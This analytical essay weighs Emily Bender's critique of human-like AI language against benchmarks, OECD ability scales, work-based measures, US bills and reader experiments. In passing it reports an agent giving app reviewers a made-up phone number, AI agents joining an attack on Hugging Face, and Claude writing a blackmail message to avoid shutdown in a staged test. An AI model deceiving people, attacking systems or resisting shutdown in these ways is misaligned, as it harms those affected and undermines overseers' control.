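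The human scores are also less reliable than they look. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined where they came from in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* One co-author, Alexander Koller, also wrote the octopus paper with Bender. For half of the eight tasks, SuperGLUE's creators had crowd workers answer a random 100 test items and took the majority vote of five workers on each, while the models answered the whole test set. A score of 89% on 100 questions has a standard error of about three points, so DeBERTa's lead of 1.4 on BoolQ could easily be due to chance. The workers who set the human score on ReCoRD earned an average of $3.60 an hour. Some answer keys were also wrong. One passage says shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but when the question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, the key's answer is "true".

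The result did show that a system trained on examples of these exercises could do about as well as briefly trained crowd workers. That was fast progress but poor evidence of general ability, as the next generation of systems made clear. Declerck and colleagues collected results in which ChatGPT, without task-specific training, scored 58.0 on COPA. Guessing would give about 50, and DeBERTa had scored 98.4. ChatGPT could handle a far wider range of requests than DeBERTa, yet it ranked lower on a benchmark for general-purpose language understanding.

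Raji and colleagues quote Microsoft's statement that the result "marks an important milestone toward general AI" as an example of benchmark scores being used as marketing. The next sentence in the research paper is a caveat that the model is "by no means" at a human level of language understanding. The caveat is fair, but it does not explain the phrase "human performance," and few readers would guess that the phrase meant a vote among crowd workers.

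### Intelligence as a yardstick

In the 2026 encyclopedia article, Bender also criticizes the concept of intelligence, which general benchmarks are supposed to measure. She calls intelligence in humans an ill-defined concept, based on race science and on the idea that one number can represent a person's cognitive abilities. She cites Stephen Jay Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), a history of attempts to rank people by skull size and IQ. She considers it no better to define AI by its similarity to humans, because that leaves open whether a system must do one thing that only people could do before, or everything that people can do.

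The history is a good reason to be wary of ranking minds by a single number, but it doesn't show that every such number is meaningless. "Ill-defined" is also too strong. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that psychologists who study mental testing do have a definition of general intelligence, and that AI researchers have largely ignored it. The psychologists start from the finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers would have to establish separately whether the same holds for machines.

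Bender's more important objection is that a test that is valid for people may be invalid for a system that reaches its answers differently. Somebody with a large vocabulary has usually read a lot, so a vocabulary test gives some idea of how well they would summarize an article. An electronic dictionary would get every word right but could not summarize anything. Bender argues that claims about AI "capabilities", a word she also rejects, extrapolate from finite benchmarks and are unsupported unless researchers have a theory of how the system gets its answers right. Testers may be mistaking a model of which words tend to occur together for reasoning.

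Human testing never met this standard. Psychologists used test scores to predict school grades long before anyone could explain how a brain solves a puzzle. They checked whether the scores predicted other outcomes, and researchers can do the same with AI systems. If a score reliably predicts how a model will do on new and different tasks, it supports claims about those tasks even if the mechanism is unknown. But researchers have to run that check on the models themselves, because the human results do not carry over.

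### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD, the intergovernmental organization that runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, published a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. More than 50 experts worked on them over five years. The indicators rate AI on nine human abilities: language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, critical thinking (together with metacognition, or awareness of one's own thinking), learning and retaining knowledge, vision, handling objects, and the intelligence of robots.

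Each ability has a five-level scale. Level 1 covers problems AI has already solved, and level 5 means full human equivalence. The OECD put current systems at level 2 or 3, depending on the ability.

The language scale combines several things, including how well a system handles meaning, how many languages it covers and how it learns. The OECD describes the levels roughly as follows.

| Level | Meaning and reasoning | Languages and learning | Typical task |
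|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | matches keywords, with no reasoning | one language; follows rules written by people | keyword search |
| 2 | produces grammatical language, with basic problem solving | the best-resourced languages; needs retraining to improve | parsing sentences |
| 3 | reliably interprets and generates correct meanings, with some logic and social reasoning | a variety of languages; improves through fine-tuning | scoring essays |
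| 4 | interprets context appropriately and analyzes complex subjects | very diverse languages; learns continuously | dialogue |
| 5 | captures style, tone and humor, with critical thinking | can learn any language on the fly from little data; learns throughout its life | describing videos |

The most advanced language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, reached roughly level 3, while Apple's Siri was at the low end of level 2. The OECD's experts found the advanced models excellent at accessing knowledge about the world but weak at reasoning, learning after their initial training, and handling nuance.

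Bender's premises conflict most obviously with level 3, since Bender and Koller deny that a system trained only on text can interpret meanings at all. This is an inference from her premises, not a report of her views on the scale. The OECD could avoid the dispute by writing that readers judge the system's output accurate. The scale also doesn't match the abilities of individual people. A witty person who speaks only English would reach level 5 for humor and level 1 for languages, and nobody can pick up any language on the fly.

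Another objection is that the OECD's scales rate different technologies together. Bender objects that the term "AI" does this too, creating the illusion of one thing that can do everything. The OECD gave language models level 3 for language, but the top performers in creativity, also at level 3, were systems such as AlphaZero, which plays board games. In problem solving, older rule-based programs reached level 2 and language models only level 1. The OECD says the scales describe the state of the art, but a reader could easily mistake the nine ratings for a profile of one machine. The OECD also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, but left it out of the beta release.

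The case for human-ability scales is strong. The OECD wants governments to be able to check companies' claims themselves, and ordinary benchmarks help little with this. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. Hardly anyone can tell from that number whether the model is ready for use across the economy. A description of what a system reliably does is easier to act on. Human abilities also change slowly, so a scale based on them should not need replacing every time a new model tops a benchmark.

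The OECD's team compared AI with people and concluded, contrary to the hype, that AI was "still well behind humans across all scales". In its chapter on social interaction, the team warns that people tend to believe AI systems are socially responsive even when they are not. Bender makes a very similar point about the ELIZA effect.

Comparing outputs doesn't have to imply a human-like mind, either. Engineers rate engines in horsepower without implying that engines resemble horses in other ways. Anyone deciding whether software can take over part of a translator's job has to compare its translations with the translator's. This is a good reply to Bender for translation, where people can compare the two texts directly. It is less convincing for "critical thinking", because horses and engines both deliver power, and it isn't clear what the common quantity would be here. For abilities that lack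 good tests, the OECD relied on expert judgment.

The ratings are also out of date. The OECD set them in November 2024, before it could assess reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. It planned a first update for early 2026, and its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* listed keeping the indicators current as a priority for that year, but it appears not to have published revised ratings. The level 1 rating of language models for problem solving is now too low, at least in mathematics. Level 2 covers mathematical problems stated in the field's usual terms, and AI systems have since proved famous conjectures of that kind. In *The OECD AI exposure measure*, the OECD (2026) uses the indicators to calculate how far AI is from meeting the requirements of each occupation, so an outdated rating would make that gap look wider than it is.

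### One number for general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) goes further than the OECD by combining scores for different abilities into a single total. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten abilities worth 10% each, including mathematics, working memory, hearing and speed. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Ten of the 30 points gained came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

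This framework addresses one of the complaints from 2021. Raji and colleagues wrote that a real test of general ability would choose its tasks systematically or on the basis of a theory. Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which summarizes a century of statistical work on mental tests. They also specify tasks instead of a fixed dataset, so that a system cannot reach 100% by mastering one set of questions.

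But the theory comes from people's test results, and nobody has shown that a machine's abilities divide the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model that can take in a whole codebase at once may seem to remember it, even though it has stored nothing and will need the same text again next time. That supports Bender's point about tests designed for people. Some items are also odd for software, such as the part of the speed score that depends on how many circles the system can draw with a mouse in 20 seconds.

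The total also depends heavily on the weights. If long-term memory storage counted for half and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 32% instead of 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable and that the total could mislead, since a system could score 90% and still be unable to form a lasting memory. They recommend publishing the full profile, but the only scores in their abstract are the two totals.

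### Paid work as the test

Newer measures assess the work a system can do and avoid the word "intelligence." In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate an AI agent's abilities. Developers can train for any task defined precisely enough to be scored automatically. An agent that could do the job may also fail the test because it is blocked by a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Kapoor and colleagues prefer to watch an agent attempt a few long tasks in the real world. Their agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store, with one avoidable human intervention after it lost track of some login details. The logs also recorded that it gave Apple's reviewers a made-up phone number, which a pass-or-fail score would have missed. A single trial like this shows that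 an agent can complete a task, but not how often it would succeed.

The Remote Labor Index is broader. It measures how often AI agents' work on real paid freelance projects is judged at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

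METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put it at up to 27 hours for public models and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. These hours measure the difficulty of the task, and the model itself may need much less time, or more.

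Several of the 2021 objections are much weaker when applied to these freelance projects. Raji and colleagues cited the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who asked whether botanists had any use for the iris classifiers that machine learning researchers kept improving, but somebody did want these projects done. A professional's finished work is also a better human standard than the vote of crowd workers. Because the client cares about the finished work, nobody has to infer a hidden ability from it, and it matters much less that the machine works differently from a person.

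Benchmark scores are weaker evidence of ability beyond the tasks tested. A professional who draws a good floor plan can usually explain it to the client and revise it next week, but a score for the finished drawing doesn't show whether an agent can do the same. The benchmarks also sample a limited range of work. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and its 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, although it also reports progress on work that is hard to score. Remote freelance projects leave out nursing, plumbing and most teaching, so the 41.3% figure for projects can't be applied to jobs in general.

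Average scores still don't show how serious the failures are. Wagstaff noted that 80% accuracy might be good enough for sorting irises, but someone who plans to eat a mushroom might want 99% or more. A 50% success rate is convenient for tracking progress, but it would be alarming in bookkeeping. Companies also still face pressure to compete on benchmarks. Baidu once cheated on ImageNet to make its products look better, and companies now announce their Remote Labor Index scores when they release a model.

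## Whether anthropomorphic language misleads the public and policymakers

The last step in Bender's argument is the claim that anthropomorphic language misleads people. If it does, readers of anthropomorphic descriptions should form different beliefs from readers of plain ones, which experiments can test. It is harder to test whether lawmakers who adopt this language write worse laws, because researchers can't observe what the same legislature would have done with different wording.

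### Trust, blame and attention

Bender says the harm occurs in three ways, starting with misplaced trust. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga, Bender and colleagues warn that people may rely too heavily on a system described in human terms, for instance in medical diagnosis. Someone who sees that a program processes data well may assume it is also good at ethical judgment. In a 2023 Scientific American opinion article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender compare chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that gives a stock reply to any question. Companies propose these systems for people who lack teachers, health care or lawyers, so those with the fewest alternatives would suffer most from misplaced trust.

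The wording can also shift blame from a company to its software. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a podcast episode from May, Bender and Hanna (2026) discuss a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted on the "existential threat" of AI. Their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, said that nobody talks about nuclear weapons as if they had agency. She said the panelists assigned all the agency to an imagined future being and left out the people who build, deploy and profit from AI. Bender agreed. In the notes to an August episode, *Working 9 to Hype* (Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, 2026), the two hosts similarly criticize chief executives who blame layoffs on "AI innovation". They think this draws attention away from job discrimination and the replacement of steady jobs with gig work.

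Finally, Hanna and Bender argue that talk of all-powerful machines distracts regulators from harms that are already happening, such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and health care. In 2023, hundreds of industry leaders signed a statement on "the risk of extinction from AI". That summer, AI executives met President Joe Biden and made voluntary commitments that Hanna and Bender call toothless. Senator Chuck Schumer also held nine AI forums that year, and Bender objects that one of them was entirely about catastrophic risks. Hanna recalls that Schumer asked participants for their "p-doom", their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Hanna and Bender's 2025 book, *The AI Con*, also mentions this forum.

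The complaint about distraction is only partly about wording. The phrase "risk of extinction from AI" attributes no thoughts or feelings to AI, and a regulator could become preoccupied with extinction even if it were described in plain language.

### What Bender wants from lawmakers

Bender favors regulation. In the 2023 article, she and Hanna urge policymakers to rely on research on documented harms, including what happens when institutions delegate authority to automated systems. They mention the disempowerment of the poor and more intensive policing of Black and Indigenous families. They distrust much of the research from company labs because outsiders cannot reproduce it and its tests often do not measure what they are supposed to.

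In the May podcast, Hanna says lawmakers have neglected discrimination, labor protections, and transparency about copyright and training data. Bender agrees, and adds that society needs a plan to stop all work from becoming gig work. She also objects to comparing an AI treaty with nuclear arms control, because nuclear powers made promises about their own actions, whereas an AI treaty would oblige governments to regulate companies. This objection is weak, because governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals that private companies made.

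Bender and Hanna have criticized both politicians who take AI seriously and those who don't. In *Senate Dot Roadmap Dot Final Dot No Really Dot Docx*, Bender and Hanna (2024) concluded that the senators behind a plan for AI legislation could have spent the time making useful laws. On November 16, 2026, soon after American voters rejected data centers in local ballots, they recorded *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. According to the episode notes, top Democrats responded to the votes by moving closer to the technology industry and to "AI safety" grifters.

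These priorities are not a draft law. *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, by Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, comes closer to one and describes the same three kinds of harm as Bender. EPIC's model legislation, the People-First Chatbot Bill, treats chatbots as products and makes developers liable for harm their chatbots cause. A court could apply such a law without deciding whether a chatbot understands anything.

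### Human terms in laws and bills

Some legislative texts already describe AI in human terms. Brookings gives examples in which tools "make" consequential decisions or perform tasks "normally requiring human intelligence". It recommends using verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for software, and reserving "decide" for the person or institution whose act has legal or material effects. A statute written this way would specify which contractor uses a face-matching program, who developed it, which data they trained it on, and what threshold counts as a match, instead of saying that "AI verifies identity".

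That version is better because it shows whom a regulator should hold responsible. But a law can describe software as making decisions and still assign every duty to a company, and Brookings notes that many state laws already specify who must test, disclose and monitor. To show that the wording itself does harm, critics would need cases in which a company escaped a duty because of how a law or policy was worded.

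Representative Brad Sherman's language is a clearer example of what worries Bender, because the human terms determine what his bill is about. According to his office's web page for *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, the bill concerns the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives, not AI as a tool in human hands. The page also mentions models capable of "deliberate deception" and "even plotting to murder".

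Other bills use human abilities as a legal threshold. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, sets up a testing program because AI is advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains", as quoted on congress.wiki. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes matching or exceeding human cognitive performance across most domains, operating autonomously for long periods, and potentially modifying itself to get around human control.

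The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would ban superintelligence outright. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary, give two definitions, and a system has to meet only one of them:

- It can equal or surpass "human cognitive performance and capabilities" in a broad range of areas or tasks, or someone could easily modify it to do so.
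- It can "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

Under the first definition, the problems with human-ability tests become legal problems. The sponsors' summary does not specify whether "human" means an average adult or an expert, or how many tasks make a broad range. Cappelletti (2026) reports for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that the ban covers a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. That wording would allow a system exactly as good as people, but the summary's wording would not. A violation could bring up to 20 years in prison, so developers would need to know which systems the ban covers.

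In May, before Sanders announced the bill, Bender objected that he treated superintelligence "as if that were a real thing". Her objection to shifting blame does not apply well to the bill, because it prohibits people and companies from developing superintelligence and punishes them if they try. The press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, promises to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. Someone can therefore believe in superintelligence and still blame the companies. Bender partly concedes this in the podcast. She says that David Krueger, an AI researcher on the panel, sounded as if he were holding technology companies accountable, and suggests that this may have been how such researchers won Sanders over.

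### Experiments on readers

Bender helped Inie and colleagues run one of the few direct tests of whether describing AI in human terms increases trust. The team invented 16 products in eight pairs, such as two legal advice systems or two drones, and wrote an anthropomorphic and a plain description of each. The 954 participants saw one product of each pair described in human terms and the other in plain terms. They then chose the one they would trust more for their own use, the one they thought would give users better output, or both.

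The wording made little difference. On personal trust, participants chose the anthropomorphic description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times (51% to 49%), a gap that could easily be due to chance. The counts for better output were similar, at 2,529 to 2,439.

People showed a small preference for descriptions with cognitive words such as "know" and "decide", but this came almost entirely from the first of two rounds, in which those words described recommendation systems and personal assistants. In the second round, Inie and colleagues used the cognitive words for tutoring and shopping products instead, and the preference disappeared for personal trust. Participants still tended to prefer the anthropomorphic descriptions of the recommendation systems and assistants, which now used words for independent action. The kind of product may therefore matter more than the kind of word.

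Making participants choose between two products also limits what the study can show. Some wrote that they distrusted both and had picked the lesser of two evils. The study measures which description people preferred, not how much they trusted either product. If human terms made people trust AI more in general, trust in both products could rise and the choice would not reveal it.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring people's views before and after they read about AI. The researchers gave participants seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles about either language models or recommendation systems. One version of the excerpts used phrases such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", where the other used "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read unedited articles about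 catastrophic risks and other severe harms. The researchers excluded people who did poorly on a reading test, which left 815 participants.

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favor of no effect means the results are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it has an effect of the size the researchers considered plausible. Bayes factors can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small, whereas a nonsignificant result on an ordinary significance test shows only that no effect was detected.

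| Comparison, across 13 outcomes | Evidence for little or no effect | Inconclusive | Evidence for an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human terms or plain terms, both technologies combined | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Human terms or plain terms, language models only | 7 | 5 | 1 (weak) |
| Human terms or plain terms, recommendation systems only | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Before and after reading the alarming articles | 3 | 8 | 2 |

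The combined results also count against the claim about blame. Participants read about accidents, such as a restaurant chatbot giving the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility. The wording had no meaningful effect on any of the three rankings. For language models alone, which are Bender's main concern, the results also favored no effect on the developer's ranking, but they were inconclusive for the AI system's ranking and for fear of losing control over AI.

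The alarming articles made people more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and less confident in safety testing (about 37). The second result is less secure because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading, and everyone received them in the same order, so the questions may account for some of the shift. After reading the alarming articles, participants also used more human terms for a chatbot in a writing task. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor they report is only 2.67, lower than the 2.89 they call weak in another comparison.

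Neither experiment tested legislators or regulators. Hou and colleagues recruited only English speakers in the United States and measured the effect of a single session, so they could not detect beliefs that build up over years. Even readers of the plain version had presumably been hearing about "artificial intelligence" for a long time. Compared with that exposure, one more article would have little effect, and rewriting it in plain language would have little benefit.

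The two versions also had the same substance, as a test of wording requires. In real articles, wording and substance often change together, because a word like "hid" adds a claim about what happened, and that claim could mislead readers. Hou and colleagues did not test this, but their results for the alarming articles suggest that content matters more than vocabulary.

The way companies design chatbots may also matter more than the way people describe them. Brookings cites evidence that realistic voices, named personas and emotional language can increase trust in a chatbot and make it seem more human.

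### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative. People who had read dramatic warnings about AI remained very concerned about its current problems. Hoes wrote in a post, quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, that participants consistently put bias, misinformation and job loss ahead of "sci-fi doom". Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's press release that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

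Campaigners have found that extinction warnings do not hold the public's attention very well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and reported that concern rose more when a message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to connect human extinction with their own lives.

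This is good evidence against the idea that fear of extinction crowds out people's other fears. Bender and Hanna's claim about policymakers is different, because a committee has a limited number of hearings even if its members can worry about two things at once. Hanna says that policymaking on extinction is "taking all the other oxygen out of the room". Her example is SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. She says it foreclosed policy on discrimination, labor and data transparency.

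The examples in the podcast do not support such a strong claim. By Bender's own count, only one of Schumer's nine forums was devoted to existential risk. California enacted AB 2013, a law on training-data transparency, in the same month that the governor vetoed SB 1047. Sanders had held a press conference with unions a few weeks before his panel, and Maréchal, who attended, thought it was mostly excellent. None of this rules out some loss of time or political effort. To measure that loss, researchers would have to compare what legislatures did about discrimination or labor before and after they began considering extinction risk.

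Maréchal says that people at progressive nonprofits have suggested allying with those who worry about extinction, since the same policies might help with both problems. She rejects this because she thinks the risk of extinction is made up. But even if she is right about the risk, a law requiring companies to disclose their training data would have the same effect whatever its supporters feared.

### The danger of understating AI

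Descriptions that make AI seem less capable than it is can also mislead policymakers. At Sanders's panel, Krueger said that skeptics had been predicting AI's limits throughout his dozen years in the field. He said that half the time AI did the supposedly impossible thing within a year, and the other half it could already do it. He gave no figures for this.

Bender and Hanna replied that benchmark scores do not show how well a system will do in the real world, and that the test questions may have been in the training data. On SWE-bench, a programming test, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. Their objection is a good reason not to treat that rise as a measure of general programming ability. But it does not show that the systems lack that ability, and evidence from paid work is harder to dismiss this way. Krueger also said that leading companies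 were using AI to write almost all their code. Hanna called this "bullshit", but AI does now write most of the code at the leading laboratories.

Williams and Tobin-Miyaji cite an MIT report that 95% of business AI pilots had produced no return on investment, and treat this as evidence that AI is much less capable than the industry claims. But a company can lose money on a capable system, and figures from 2025 soon go out of date, as the rise in Remote Labor Index scores shows.

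Bender's own phrasing can mislead regulators. In May she described AI agents as text-extruding machines that people connect to other software to get "random actions taken in the world". Two months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their actions were directed at the same target, so "random" describes them poorly, and a regulator who believed that description would have less reason to ask how securely a company contains its agents.

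A defender of Bender can reply that warnings do not need human terms. The panel also discussed an Anthropic experiment in which Claude produced a blackmail message. The physicist Max Tegmark told the audience that the AI "came up with the idea itself to avoid being shut down". Bender said that Anthropic had done some interactive fiction with Claude and got a sequence of tokens that roughly matched the story. Tegmark did not mention that the scenario was invented, and Bender's description gives little idea of why the result might matter to a company that connects Claude to its email. A more useful report would be: "In an invented scenario, Claude generated an email threatening to reveal an executive's affair unless he canceled its shutdown."

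The same approach can work in legislation. Sanders and Casar want their proposed agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities "like subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". Apart from the word "capabilities", this wording describes what a system does, and testers can check for that behavior without comparing the system to a person. Such a rule would still need to specify the tests, and it would be less useful against dangers nobody has observed yet.

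Plainer wording would not end Bender's disagreement with Sanders, because they also make different predictions about AI. When Krueger said he would be surprised if superintelligence took 20 years, Bender joked that she would be too, "'cause I think it's never gonna happen!" A lawmaker could follow all of her advice about wording and still think her prediction is wrong.
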